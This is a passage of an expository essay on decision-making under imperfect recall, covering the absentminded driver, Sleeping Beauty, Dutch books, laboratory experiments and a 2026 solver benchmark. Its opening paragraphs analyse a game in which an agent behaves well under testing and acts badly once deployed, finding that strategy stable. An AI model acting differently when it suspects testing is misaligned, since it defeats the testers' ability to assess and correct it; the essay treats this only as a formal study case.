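In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published a benchmark of 61 such problems, some with more than ten million points in the tree. In the first family of problems, an agent searches for members of hidden groups and, for privacy reasons, forgets every candidate who turned out not to belong. The second family consists of random trees. In the third, a tester runs an agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent can't tell whether it is being tested or has been deployed.

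A small problem of this third kind has the same trap as the gloves. The agent gets 10 for acting badly once deployed and 1 for acting well, but if it acts badly in a test, it gets 0 and the game ends. The tester runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. An agent that always acts badly earns 2 on average, because a fifth of the time it is deployed without a test and gets 10. It thinks it is in a test with probability 4/5, so acting well just this once is worth 1.8, while acting badly is worth 2. Always acting badly is therefore stable, even though acting well about 55% of the time would earn about 2.43.

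The benchmark compares Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the global optimum, with gradient descent (including a tuned variant, AMSGrad) and regret matching, which look for stable policies. For each act, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that act would have done than the current policy, then chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. A version called RM+ resets negative totals to zero.

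| Method | Problems on which it converged, of 61 | Problems on which it matched the best value any method found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 | 22 |
| Gradient descent | 44 | 27 |
| AMSGrad | 60 | 37 |
| Regret matching | 51 | 43 |
| RM+ | 55 | 43 |

Gurobi was slow even on problems it finished. On a testing problem with 13,000 points, it took more than four minutes to find a policy that gradient descent and RM+ each found in about a second. On one with 540,000 points, it had reached a value of only 6.41 when time ran out, while RM+ reached 8.54 in under 20 seconds. RM+ also beat gradient descent on many of the larger problems. On a testing problem with four million points, both reached 14.01, but RM+ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. If anything, the comparison favored the gradient methods, because they ran with several settings and only the best one counted, while regret matching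 has no settings to tune. AMSGrad converged more often than either version of regret matching but found the best value less often.

These results are encouraging for stable policies in practice. In every problem that Tewolde and colleagues report individually and that Gurobi finished solving, the local methods also found the optimum. The results on random trees are less encouraging. On one tree with 24,000 points, gradient descent and RM+ both settled on policies worth 0.66, although Gurobi had already found one worth 0.72 without finishing. Like AA, those policies are stable but not optimal. Tewolde and colleagues also construct a problem in which all the local methods settle on a policy arbitrarily far below the best.

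### Drivers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, thought that standard methods could not make subjects absentminded, so they tested Gilboa's version of the driver's problem with pairs of subjects. Both members of a pair received the same payoff, and each chose without knowing which exit was theirs. When the experimenters kept rematching subjects at random, behavior strongly supported the equilibrium that coincides with the driver's best plan. When the same two people played together repeatedly, they learned to coordinate, with one continuing and the other turning off.

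The change between the two treatments fits the theory well, since only partners who stay together can settle who does what. It is weaker evidence about forgetting. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, object that a subject with a partner is also gambling with someone else's money and may want to leave the partner a decision to make.

Deck and Sarangi made individual subjects forget by overloading them. They gave 54 people handheld computers, often in busy places such as a student union. Every five seconds the screen showed a road map with three payoffs and, beside it, a letter to match. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, and the subject's first choice applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second exit. Afterwards, subjects were asked which maps they had seen. Excluding the maps from the first and last periods, they averaged 7.53 correct answers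 out of 14, compared with the 7 expected from guessing.

One map paid $1 at the first exit, $5 at the second and $2 at the end, which is the driver's problem with 1 added to every payoff. The best policy is to turn off a third of the time. About 65% of subjects turned off on each of the two showings, as one would expect if they couldn't tell the showings apart. They averaged about $1.80, while always continuing would have earned them $2 and the best policy an average of $2.33.

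This behavior isn't stable act by act either, because someone who expects to turn off 65% of the time at the other exit should continue at this one. The behavior is close to that of a driver who dropped the 2/3 plan and continued with probability 1/3, and Deck and Sarangi take it as evidence that people are caught in the paradox. But another of their maps suggests a simpler explanation. It paid $2, $5 and $4, so continuing every time was best both in advance and at the exit. Even so, 64% of subjects took the first exit, perhaps just because they were drawn to the $5.

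Deck and Sarangi also asked subjects to program a car in advance, and more than half of them programmed it to stay on the road in the driver's problem after taking the first exit themselves. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the subjects programmed the car after driving and so were not abandoning a plan. They could also only program it to turn off at every exit or at none, so a subject who wanted to continue two thirds of the time could not program it to do that.

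## The view that whatever it chooses now it will choose every time

The exits look the same to the driver, so an argument that changes his choice at this one should also change his choice at the next. He therefore seems to be choosing a rule for this exit and any later one, rather than a single act with his choice at the other exit already fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein state the extreme form of this assumption, in which a single self makes every choice in the information set and expects to follow the same rule if it returns there.

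Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, make a similar argument against the act-by-act view. The supposed two agents are the same person at two times and reason in the same way, so if one changed his choice, the other seems likely to change his too.

### How the assumption leads to five ninths

Suppose the driver has been continuing with probability p and now considers a new rule, q. His belief about where he is comes from the old rule, since only his old choices could have brought him here. If he gives the first exit probability a, his expected payoff from the new rule, a(4q − 3q²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3q), is highest at q = (7a − 3)/(6a), as before. With frequency beliefs, a = 1/(1 + p), and the formula simplifies to

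q = 2/3 − p/2.

A driver who has been using 2/3 should therefore switch to 1/3. But if 1/3 had been his rule all along, he would think it more likely that he was at the first exit (3/4 instead of 3/5) and would prefer 1/2. From 1/2 he would move to 5/12, and from there to 11/24. Each revision halves his distance from 4/9, the only rule he would not want to replace. Under that rule, he turns off with probability 5/9 and, when at an exit, believes with probability 9/13 that it is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein call such a rule *time consistent*.

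Evaluated from the bar, the rule has an expected payoff of 4 · 4/9 − 3 · 16/81 = 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the best plan. It gets him home slightly more often, on 20 trips in 81 instead of 18, but he ends up in the disastrous area on five ninths of his trips instead of a third. He would do better by tossing a fair coin at each intersection, which has an expected payoff of 1.25.

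Per-history beliefs don't remove the conflict. They divide the weight of each whole trip among its visits, so the first exit gets probability 1 − p/2. With that belief, the only rule he would keep is tossing a fair coin.

### What speaks for choosing a rule

The self-replacing program provides a mechanism for this assumption. Typing N replaces the program with a fixed rule, so the driver's present act really does determine what happens at the next exit, even though he isn't there yet.

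If the program's answer is 2/3 and he believes he has accepted it at any earlier exit, he prefers every replacement with a continuation probability strictly between 0 and 2/3. If the answer is 4/9, he prefers no replacement. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that only the time-consistent rule always passes this test, though they add that it is easy to find other tests it fails.

The result depends on his belief that he typed Y before. Suppose the program's answer is 2/3, the replacement is 1/3, and he is disposed to type N whenever he is asked. When he is asked, he can infer that he is at the first exit, because otherwise he would already have erased the program. Typing N is worth 1, while typing Y now and N at the second exit, if he gets there, is worth 2. So, like the driver without a coin, he should type Y if he expects to type N, and N if he expects to type Y.

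Choosing a rule has a clearer advantage when the agent already follows a bad policy. On the act-by-act view, the man with the gloves has no reason to change even his worst policy, which is to use the cupboard a third of the time. But if his decision about this glove will also hold for the next, always using the cupboard is worth 2 if this is the first glove and 2/3 if it is the second. His current policy is worth 2/3 in either case, so he switches.

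The help is less certain if he always uses the drawer. Switching to the cupboard is worth 2 if this is the first glove and 0 if it is the second. The average is 1, the same as the drawer, so he would switch only if having both gloves in the cupboard were worth more than 2.

If he knows that he is holding the first glove and will only forget where he put it, the difficulty disappears, because he can choose the cupboard for both. This case is covered by a general result that Piccione and Rubinstein prove. If an agent isn't absentminded, and chance never leads it through different information sets to moments it can't tell apart, then a policy is time consistent if and only if it is best in advance. The result doesn't cover the driver, who is absentminded, or the left-or-right game, in which the agent sees what chance did and then forgets it.

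### What speaks against it

The driver expects to repeat his reasoning at the next exit, and he would also have gone through it at the previous one. Yet the calculation applies his new rule only to future choices and leaves his belief about the past unchanged. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, calls this a mistake and credits Aumann, Hart and Perry with pointing it out. Requiring the belief to match the final rule doesn't correct the mistake. A driver who uses 4/9 is right to assign probability 9/13 to being at the first exit, but he also uses 9/13 to evaluate a rule of 2/3, and a driver who followed that rule would be at the first exit on only 3/5 of his visits.

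One can reply that the driver cannot change the past. LessWrong's *absent minded driver dilemma* describes the reasoning that he is either already at the second exit or not, and no new policy can change that. The reply is sound if choosing a rule now *causes* him to follow it later, as erasing the program would. It fails if his choice is only *evidence* of how someone who reasons as he does will behave, because the choice is equally good evidence of how such a person behaves at the earlier exit.

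On the evidential reading, his belief must vary with the rule he is considering. With frequency beliefs, the best p is then about 0.53, a figure Milano and Perea also reach by a different method. With per-history beliefs, it is 2/3, as Schwarz shows. For a driver without a coin, this reading supports the original plan to continue. If he is someone who turns off, he must be at the first exit and will get 0, but if he continues, he will get 1.

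Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, also argues that the driver only seems to have a reason to abandon his plan. As Milano and Perea describe the argument, a driver at an exit realizes that he may already be at the second one, where it is too late to carry out any policy at both exits, so he is no longer comparing the options he compared in the bar.

Another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples shows how badly a switch can turn out. An agent chooses L or R on two occasions it can't tell apart, then makes a third choice that it recognizes as the third. Choosing L, L, L yields 1, choosing L, R, R yields 3, and everything else yields 0. The best policy is always to choose L, with no coin toss. But at either of the first two choices, the agent thinks it equally likely to be at each, so switching to R from now on seems to be worth 1.5, because it would yield 3 if this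 were the second choice. An agent that follows this reasoning will already do so at the first choice, so it always picks R there and gets 0.

The driver who settles on 4/9 loses less than that, collecting about 356 over 300 trips instead of 400. Still, if he could fix one rule for every exit, he would have no reason to choose 4/9.

### Whether the question has one answer

Piccione and Rubinstein use 4/9 to show that the usual model of a decision problem leaves out facts on which the answer depends; they do not recommend it. The driver's tree does not specify whether the agent can choose when to decide, whether there is a planning stage or the agent decides only when it acts, whether it can change its policy along the way and then change it again, or whether it can randomize. Theorists had no need to specify these facts for agents with perfect recall, because none of them affects what the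 best behavior is in that case.

Aumann, Hart and Perry complained that nobody had produced an explicit scenario showing the paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that it would be just as hard to produce the barber who shaves all those, and only those, who do not shave themselves. They weren't surprised that specific assumptions remove the paradox, since their critics had removed it with assumptions that differed widely from one another. Theorists still remove it this way. For example, *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) rebuilds the problem in a new formal framework and again arrives at 2/3.

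Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, rejects the idea that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation. But he thinks Gilboa's two-agent game clears up a related puzzle noticed by Grove and Halpern. The driver expects a payoff of 4/3 in the bar but 1.6 at an exit, although he always knew he would reach one. In Gilboa's game, each agent gets to act with probability 5/6. Otherwise the other agent has already turned off at the first exit, for a payoff of 0. Since 5/6 · 1.6 = 4/3, the figure is higher at an exit because being called on to act is good news. The single driver gets no such news, so this explanation applies to him only if he is willing to think of himself as one of two agents.

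In *A Note On Imperfect Recall*, Binmore suggests that the paradox is less telling when the driver's uncertainty can be read as a frequency, as when he makes the trip many times. Binmore also holds that the right way to proceed will stay mysterious without "satisfactory algorithmic models of the players we study", a remark that Piccione and Rubinstein quote with approval. Such a model would have to specify the procedure by which the driver reasons, including what it stores and what it can alter. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that there are several reasonable ways to analyze the driver's problem, and that theorists can at most clarify the logic of each.

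This is convincing as a criticism of the model, since the decision tree is the same whether or not the driver can bind himself at an exit. It gives less support to 4/9 as advice for the driver in the story, who has no way to bind himself at the next exit.

### Modeling what the agent knows about its own policy

Halpern's *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* describes a way to supply the missing facts. Computer scientists had already used it to model distributed systems, and Halpern applied it to forgetful agents in a 1997 response to the paradox. The model records what has happened in the world and, separately, the agent's *local state*, which contains all the information the agent has at that moment and may include the policy it is using. The agent can't tell two moments apart exactly when its local state is the same at both. Theorists therefore derive information sets from the agent's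 local states instead of stipulating them.

Halpern applies this to the left-or-right game. Suppose that after chance goes left, the agent drops its plan to stop and adopts a new policy of continuing and choosing L. If its local state includes its current policy, then when it chooses between L and R it can infer from the policy that chance went left, which it was supposed to have forgotten. Its average payoff rises from 3 to 3.5. If its local state doesn't include the policy, it can't make use of the switch. The inconsistency disappears in both cases, but the modeler has to specify which one applies.

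If the driver can change his rule and also tell at each exit which rule he is using, he can leave the bar with the rule "continue", switch to "turn off" as he passes the first exit, and get home every time. The rule then serves as a reminder, like the pebble on the dashboard. To arrive at 4/9, he must be able to change what he will do at the next exit but be unable to notice there that he has changed it. A dial without markings would make this possible, but the original story has nothing like one.

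Halpern's 1997 paper also proposed that an agent reviewing its policy should assume it has reached the information set for the first time. This makes the driver content with 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption hard to justify. A driver who wants to change his plan can perhaps infer that this is his first opportunity, since he would have taken an earlier one, but a driver who decides to keep his plan has no reason to rule out being at the second exit.

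The table shows which p follows from each set of assumptions when the driver can randomize, and what he then averages per trip.

| What the driver assumes | Belief that this is the first exit | p | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| He chooses one rule in the bar and keeps it | not needed | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| He controls only this act, and expects to do at the other exit what he finds best here | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
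| He reviews his plan only on first reaching an exit | 1 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| He replaces a plan of 2/3 once, for this exit and any later one | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| He chooses for this exit and any later one, and must have no wish to revise; frequency beliefs | 9/13 | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| The same, with per-history beliefs | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| His choice holds at every exit, earlier ones included; frequency beliefs | about 0.65 | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
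| The same, with per-history beliefs | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 |

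## What a forgetful agent should believe about where it is, and whether it can be made to lose money

Some rows of that table differ only in what the driver believes about where he is. The two belief rules are hard to test with his case because his beliefs depend on the probability he is trying to choose. Another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples is easier to use because the agent's policy stays fixed.

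A fair coin lands L or R. After L, the agent reaches an information set once. After R, it reaches that set, continues, and reaches it again. It can't tell these three visits apart.

Frequency beliefs depend on how often each kind of visit occurs. In 1,000 runs, each of the three kinds occurs about 500 times, so each has probability 1/3. Per-history beliefs assign 1/2 to each result of the coin and then split R's half equally between its two visits, so the visit after L has probability 1/2 and each visit after R has probability 1/4.

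Philosophers call this the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) summarizes the arguments for two answers. Halfers say 1/2, because she would wake however the coin landed and so learns nothing about it by waking. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

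### A bet that comes back

One way to test a belief is to let the agent bet on it. Suppose that at every visit someone offers the agent a bet that wins 1.10 if it is at L and loses 1 otherwise. With per-history beliefs, accepting seems to be worth

1/2 · 1.10 − 1/2 · 1 = 0.05,

so an agent that cares only about its average winnings accepts. It will accept at every visit, for the same reason. After L it wins 1.10 once, but after R it loses 1 twice, and its average result is

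1/2 · 1.10 − 1/2 · 2 = −0.45.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this a sort of "money pump". With frequency beliefs, the agent values the bet at 1/3 · 1.10 − 2/3 · 1 = −0.30 and declines. This value matches the average loss per offer, since over 1,000 runs an agent that always accepts takes the bet about 1,500 times and loses about 450.

The agent lost money because it used per-history beliefs and also valued the bet as if it would take it just once, so its loss is not a decisive argument for frequency beliefs. If it had kept those beliefs but assumed that it would choose the same way at every visit, it would have recognized that accepting costs 2 after R. It would then have valued acceptance at −0.45, the correct average per run, and declined.

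The agent should account for the second visit after R exactly once. It can do this by using frequency beliefs, which give R twice the weight of L, or by counting the payoff from its choice at every visit. An agent that does neither accepts the 1.10 bet. An agent that does both counts the second visit twice and becomes too cautious. If the prize at L rises to 2.50, for example, accepting every time is worth 1/2 · 2.50 − 1/2 · 2 = 0.25 per run, but this agent calculates 1/3 · 2.50 − 2/3 · 2 = −0.50 and declines.

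| Beliefs | How the agent judges an offer | Value it puts on the 1.10 bet | Value it puts on the 2.50 bet | Prize at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | This act alone | −0.30 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Per-history | Same choice at every visit | −0.45 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Per-history | This act alone | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Frequency | Same choice at every visit | −0.97 | −0.50 | 4 |

An agent that always accepts breaks even at a prize of 2, so only the first two pairings get every such bet right.

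### From an average loss to a certain one

The 1.10 bet loses on average, but the agent comes out ahead whenever the coin lands L. In 2004 Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers, a set of bets that loses them money however the coin lands. On Sunday, Beauty buys a bet for 15 that pays 30 on tails. At each waking, she buys a bet for 10 that pays 20 on heads. If she gives heads probability 1/2 throughout, each bet looks fair to her, and slightly better terms would make her want it. After heads she loses 15 on the Sunday bet and gains 10 on the waking bet, for a net loss of 5. After tails she gains 15 on the Sunday bet but loses 10 at each of two wakings, which is also a net loss of 5.

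Beauty avoids the loss if she uses evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. Buying the second bet now is evidence that she also buys it at the other waking, if there is one, so she expects 1/2 · 10 − 1/2 · 20 = −5 and refuses. Conitzer credits this reply to Draper and Pust, who built on an earlier point by Arntzenius. Frequency beliefs match causal decision theory, which judges the present act alone, and per-history beliefs match evidential decision theory. Briggs proved in 2010 that both matched pairings are immune to Dutch books, in the original problem and in variants of it.

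The overcautious agent can still be made to lose money, because a bookmaker can offer it the other side of a bet it undervalues. Suppose the bookmaker offers a bet at every visit that loses 2.50 at L and wins 1 otherwise. The agent values this at 2/3 · 2 − 1/3 · 2.50 = 0.50 and accepts. Before the coin toss, the bookmaker also offers a bet that wins 2.30 on L and loses 2.20 on R, which the agent accepts because it is worth 0.05. Together, the bets lose 0.20 whichever way the coin lands.

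So betting results can't settle what Beauty should believe unless she already knows which decision theory to use. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the answer 1/2 against Hitchcock's bets by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem. This defense is consistent, but it makes the halfer's belief depend on a contested theory of choice.

Cooper and colleagues study a similar trade between beliefs and decision rules in Newcomb's problem. Someone facing the boxes might think they could be in a simulation that the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the closed box. If so, taking only that box may *cause* the predictor to fill it, and causal decision theory may then recommend the policy that would be best to choose in advance.

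### A passenger who buys a ticket only on the road

The halfer's argument was that Beauty learns nothing by waking, since she always knew that she would. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that nothing new has come in and say that the probability changes anyway. They put a passenger in a car that turns off at each of two identical intersections with probability 1/2. He has no control over the car and can't remember whether it has already passed one. At the start, the probability that the car will get past both is 1/4. At an intersection he gives probability 2/3 to its being the first and 1/3 to its being the second, so the probability becomes

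2/3 · 1/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/3.

Someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car gets past both intersections. At the start the ticket is worth $25, so he would lose $5 on average by buying it. At an intersection it is worth $33.33, so he expects to gain $3.33. But if he is certain to reach an intersection and buy the ticket there, why not buy it at the start?

The number of tickets he buys would vary, because buying at every intersection gets him one ticket if the car turns off at the first and two if it goes further. At the first intersection the ticket loses $5, as it did at the start. At the second it gains $20, and he reaches the second half the time, so on average he makes −5 + 1/2 · 20 = $5 per trip. Dividing that by the average of 1.5 intersections per trip gives the $3.33 he expected each time.

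Per-history beliefs leave the probability at 1/4. With that probability, the passenger turns down a profitable offer if he judges each ticket alone. If he counts the tickets he would buy at both intersections, he calculates the correct $5 and buys.

The paper's other example shows that beliefs can change without news even when the agent isn't absentminded. The passenger gives one destination probability 1/3 at the start and is certain that he will later give it 1/2. This can happen if there are three equally likely routes and two information sets, where one route passes through both sets and the other two pass through one set each, a different one for each route. The two belief rules agree in this case because no route passes through the same set twice. So even someone with per-history beliefs must sometimes expect to change their mind without learning anything they didn't expect.

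### Where the two matched pairings part

Both matched pairings price these bets correctly, but most choices are not bets. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2017) considers additive games, in which the payoffs from separate decisions add up. He proves that a thirder who uses causal decision theory always maximizes the payout expected in advance in these games, while a halfer who uses it sometimes does not. Conitzer warns against inferring which beliefs are correct from results like these, because an agent can act strangely for reasons unrelated to its beliefs.

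The man with the gloves is such a case. His payoffs for the two gloves can't simply be added, because the value of putting one in the cupboard depends on where the other is. With frequency beliefs, he can be right about how likely he is to be holding the first glove and still keep both in the drawer forever if he judges each act alone. Under the other matched pairing, he compares keeping both gloves in the drawer, worth 1, with putting both in the cupboard, worth 2, and chooses the cupboard. Unlike the driver who chooses a rule for this exit and any later one, he also counts the glove he may already have put away.

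Tewolde and colleagues (2023) give the general result, which they credit to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). The best policy the agent could choose in advance is also stable when the agent holds per-history beliefs and treats its choice as applying at every visit. Any policy that is stable in this way is also stable when the agent holds frequency beliefs and evaluates each act separately, but the reverse is not always true.

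Their example has two information sets. At the first, which the agent may visit twice, it chooses L, C or R, and at the second it chooses X or Y. It gets 5 for L, then R, then X, 1 for R on the first visit and then Y, and 0 for anything else. If it always chooses C and plans on X, changing any single act still earns 0, so the act-by-act agent doesn't change. An agent that counts every visit sees that tossing a coin between L and R at each visit would earn 5/4 on average. But it can also get stuck at R and then Y, which earns 1, because it can't do better by changing its behavior at either information set alone.

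The man would be stuck in the same way if he could tell when he was on the second glove. The gloves would then belong to different information sets, and the two matched pairings would coincide, as they always do without absentmindedness. One might still let him count both gloves, on the grounds that he reasons in the same way about each.

Conitzer's 2015 paper shows how this can go wrong. Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and she can see only the color of her room. A coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second toss decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color from Monday's. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins 9 if Tuesday's room is the opposite color and loses 24 if it is grey.

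Suppose she is in a white room. Three equally likely histories remain: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains one white room, so halfers and thirders both give each history probability 1/3. If she considers this bet alone, she expects 2/3 · 9 − 1/3 · 24 = −2 and declines. But a black room mirrors this one, so accepting here is strong evidence that she would accept there too. If she also counts that bet, she expects 2/3 · 18 − 1/3 · 24 = 4 and accepts.

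She is wrong to accept. The second coin is fair, so always accepting gains 18 half the time and loses 24 half the time, an average loss of 3. If she also takes an advance bet that wins 22 on "grey" and loses 20 on "opposite", she is certain to lose 2. Her reasoning is biased because seeing white rules out the history "black then grey", the only one where accepting in a black room loses money, so she counts the gains from black rooms but not the losses.

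Tewolde and colleagues' version of evidential decision theory avoids this trap because it assumes the same choice only within one information set, and white and black rooms belong to different ones. That restriction needs a defense. If her choice is evidence about what she does when she sees exactly the same thing, it is hard to say why it isn't evidence when only the paint differs.

Colored paper creates a problem for per-history beliefs even when nobody is betting. Suppose one coin again determines whether there is one visit (L) or two, and a second coin determines whether the agent sees red paper at the first visit and blue at any second visit, or the reverse. When the agent sees red, three of the four histories remain possible, and each contains one red visit. On the usual reading of the per-history rule, the probability of L falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and seeing blue would lower it by the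 same amount. Briggs counted this instability against halfing. Frequency beliefs give 1/3 with or without the paper.

### Does avoiding a sure loss require 0.53?

Milano and Perea reject the premise that the driver learns nothing at an exit. In their model, a trip has three possible endings and two time periods, which makes six possibilities. In one of them, the driver has already turned off and is spending the second period on his way to the disastrous area. Seeing an exit rules this out. If the two periods were equally likely before he saw the exit, ordinary Bayesian updating gives him frequency beliefs, with probability 1/(1 + p) of being at the first exit.

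He next chooses the p that maximizes the expected payoff of the trip he is on, which comes to

2(4p − 3p²) / (1 + p).

The 2 is there because every trip with a nonzero payoff passes two exits. This expression is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where it equals 1.67, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3.

This repeats the forum commenter's double counting and the overcautious pairing from the coin problem. Over 300 trips, a driver who uses 0.53 collects less than one who uses 2/3 (about 383 instead of 400), but he scores higher on Milano and Perea's measure because he makes fewer visits to exits (about 458 instead of 500). Milano and Perea acknowledge that their answer agrees with combining evidential decision theory and thirding, but say their reasoning doesn't depend on evidential decision theory.

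They argue for 0.53 as the only plan that is both best for the driver once he sees an exit and immune to a sure loss. They consider two bets on whether the trip ends safely, at home or at the motel. The driver takes one in the bar and the other at every exit, so on a safe trip he takes the second bet twice. They prove that he avoids a sure loss on every such pair of bets if and only if the odds he gives a safe ending at an exit are exactly double those he gives in the bar.

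But frequency beliefs meet this condition whatever p is. With p = 2/3, the odds in the bar are 2 to 1. At an exit they are 4 to 1, because 400 of the 500 visits belong to safe trips. With p = 0.53, the odds are about 1.12 to 1 and 2.23 to 1. The theorem therefore determines what the driver should believe once he has a p, but not which p he should choose. A driver who keeps to 2/3 and holds frequency beliefs is just as safe from the bookmaker, so Milano and Perea are wrong to say that committing to 2/3 would expose him to a sure loss.

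Milano and Perea also judge bets and driving by different standards. When the driver considers a bet at an exit, they have him value that bet alone, since he has no immediate control over what he does at the other exit, but when he considers p, they have him assume that it holds at both. If he valued bets the way he values p, he would lose money. Suppose p = 0.53 and he is offered a bet at each exit that pays 1 if the trip ends safely and costs 3 if it doesn't. He would value the bet at about 0.45 and accept it each time, but he would lose about 0.36 per trip.

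They notice that a different way of updating restores 2/3. When the driver rules out a possibility, this method moves its weight to the nearest one that remains, the first period of the same trip, and so gives him per-history beliefs. They reject the method because it allows a sure loss, but it does so only if he values each bet alone. He is immune to a sure loss if he counts the bets at both exits together, as he does when he evaluates p.

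Milano and Perea accept that 2/3 is the best policy when judged from the bar, and that a driver who must fix his policy there should choose it. They think a driver who can still choose on the road should use 0.53, because he would regret having committed himself to anything else. Using 0.53 avoids that regret, but he averages about 1.28 per trip instead of 1.33, and he loses the difference even if no bookmaker offers him bets.

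### What the loss says about the agent

An agent with cyclic preferences can also lose money to a series of trades, but the preferences of the agent that takes the 1.10 bet are not cyclic. It prefers more money to less at every visit. It would stop losing if it switched to frequency beliefs or counted its choice at every visit, and neither change would alter its ranking of outcomes.

*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* uses a related point to defend causal decision theorists. A Dutch book is supposed to reveal an inconsistency in how an agent values things, but in some set-ups a causal decision theorist loses money without being inconsistent in this way. This defense applies to the forgetful agent's preferences, but not to its calculations. The agent expects to gain 0.05 from each offer of the 1.10 bet, while a policy of accepting loses 0.30 per offer, which the agent could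 have worked out before the coin was tossed.

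## When repeating or undoing a step is the best policy

The agent that takes the 1.10 bet at every visit repeats a step it should never have taken. More often, a step is worth taking once and does harm only if repeated. A forgetful agent then has to weigh the risk of repeating the step against the risk of never taking it.

### A step worth doing once

Suppose an agent needs to do a step once and gets two chances to do it. It can't tell the two chances apart or see whether it has already done the step. Doing the step once is worth 1, never doing it is worth 0, and doing it twice is worth 1 − c, where c is the penalty for repeating it. An agent with memory would do the step at the first chance, do nothing at the second, and get 1.

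Without memory, the agent can only pick a probability q of acting and use it both times. It acts exactly once with probability 2q(1 − q) and twice with probability q², so its expected payoff is

2q(1 − q) + (1 − c)q² = 2q − (1 + c)q².

The payoff is highest at q = 1/(1 + c), where it also equals 1/(1 + c). The driver's problem is the case c = 1/2 with every payoff doubled, so the formula again gives 2/3. Because the curve has a single peak, an agent that judges one act at a time can't settle into a bad habit here, whereas the man with the gloves did.

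If c = 0, repeating the step is harmless, like saving a file that is already saved. The agent should act every time. It then does the step twice in every run and still gets the full 1, so remembering would gain it nothing.

If c = 1, the second act cancels the first, like a second press on a button that turns a lamp on and off. Always pressing and never pressing both earn 0. The best policy is to press half the time, which earns 1/2. In a quarter of its runs the agent turns the lamp on and then off again, and in another quarter it never touches the button. It wants the lamp on throughout. (An agent that sees the lamp burning but has forgotten why may turn it off on purpose, which is a different problem.)

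If c = 3, repeating the step does more harm than the step does good, as a double dose of a medicine might. The agent should act with a probability of only 1/4 at each opportunity. On average, out of 16 runs, it then misses the dose in nine, takes it once in six and takes it twice in one. The expected payoff is only 1/4, but no other policy with the same memory does better.

Under the best policy, runs in which the agent never acts outnumber runs in which it acts twice by c² to 1. So a forgetful agent following this policy will usually make both kinds of mistake, and will make the less harmful one more often.

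Adding more occasions doesn't change this much. If the choice comes up ten times and only doing the step exactly once is worth anything, the agent should act with probability 1/10 each time. It then succeeds in about 39% of runs, never acts in 35% and repeats the step in 26%. The lamp case is different because all that matters is whether the number of presses is odd or even. If the agent knows that the button will come up three times, it should press it every time. The second press undoes the first, but the third leaves the lamp on.

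### Looking before acting

Now let the agent look first. Looking costs k and shows whether the step is done. If it isn't, the agent acts, and if it is, the agent leaves it alone. Say the agent looks with probability s on each occasion and otherwise does nothing. The step gets done unless the agent fails to look both times, so the expected payoff is

1 − (1 − s)² − 2ks = 2(1 − k)s − s²,

which is highest at s = 1 − k and comes to (1 − k)².

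The agent could also mix the two methods, sometimes looking and sometimes acting blind, but this never helps. If we fix the total probability of doing one or the other, the payoff is linear in the share of blind acts, so the best share is either all or none. Looking therefore beats acting blind when (1 − k)² is more than 1/(1 + c), or

k < 1 − 1/√(1 + c).

| Cost of a repeat (c) | Best chance of acting blind, and its expected payoff | Runs without the step | Runs with a repeat | Looking is better if it costs less than |
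|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 11% | 44% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 25% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 56% | 6% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 79% | 1% | 0.67 |

In the double-dose example, looking is worth up to half the value of the dose. If looking uses up a tenth of the dose's value, the agent should look 90% of the time, which raises its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.81.

This is why rereading and rechecking are so often rational for an agent that forgets. With k = 0.1, the agent looks twice in 81% of its runs, and the second time it always finds the step already done. It finds nothing to do in about 45% of all its looks. The agent can't choose to skip only the second look, because it doesn't know whether it has already looked, though an onlooker who remembers the first look will think the second pointless. Even an agent that can't randomize, and so looks every time,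 gets 1 − 2k, or 0.80, almost as much as one that can.

Looking can also be wasteful. If c = 0.1, a look is worthwhile only if it lowers the payoff by less than about 0.05, so an agent that rereads a long record to avoid a nearly harmless repeat would do better to repeat the step. Leaving a mark when it acts often lowers the agent's payoff less than looking does, because the agent incurs that loss only once. If making a mark lowers the payoff by m and seeing it later takes nothing more away, the mark is worth 1 − m. At k = 0.1, that beats looking as long as m is below 0.19.

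### Trying again after a failure

Unlike a second press in the lamp problem, a failed act often changes nothing the agent can see. If the agent pushes a stuck door, the door looks just as it did before. An agent whose choice depends only on what it sees then faces the same choice again, and makes it with the same probabilities as before the push.

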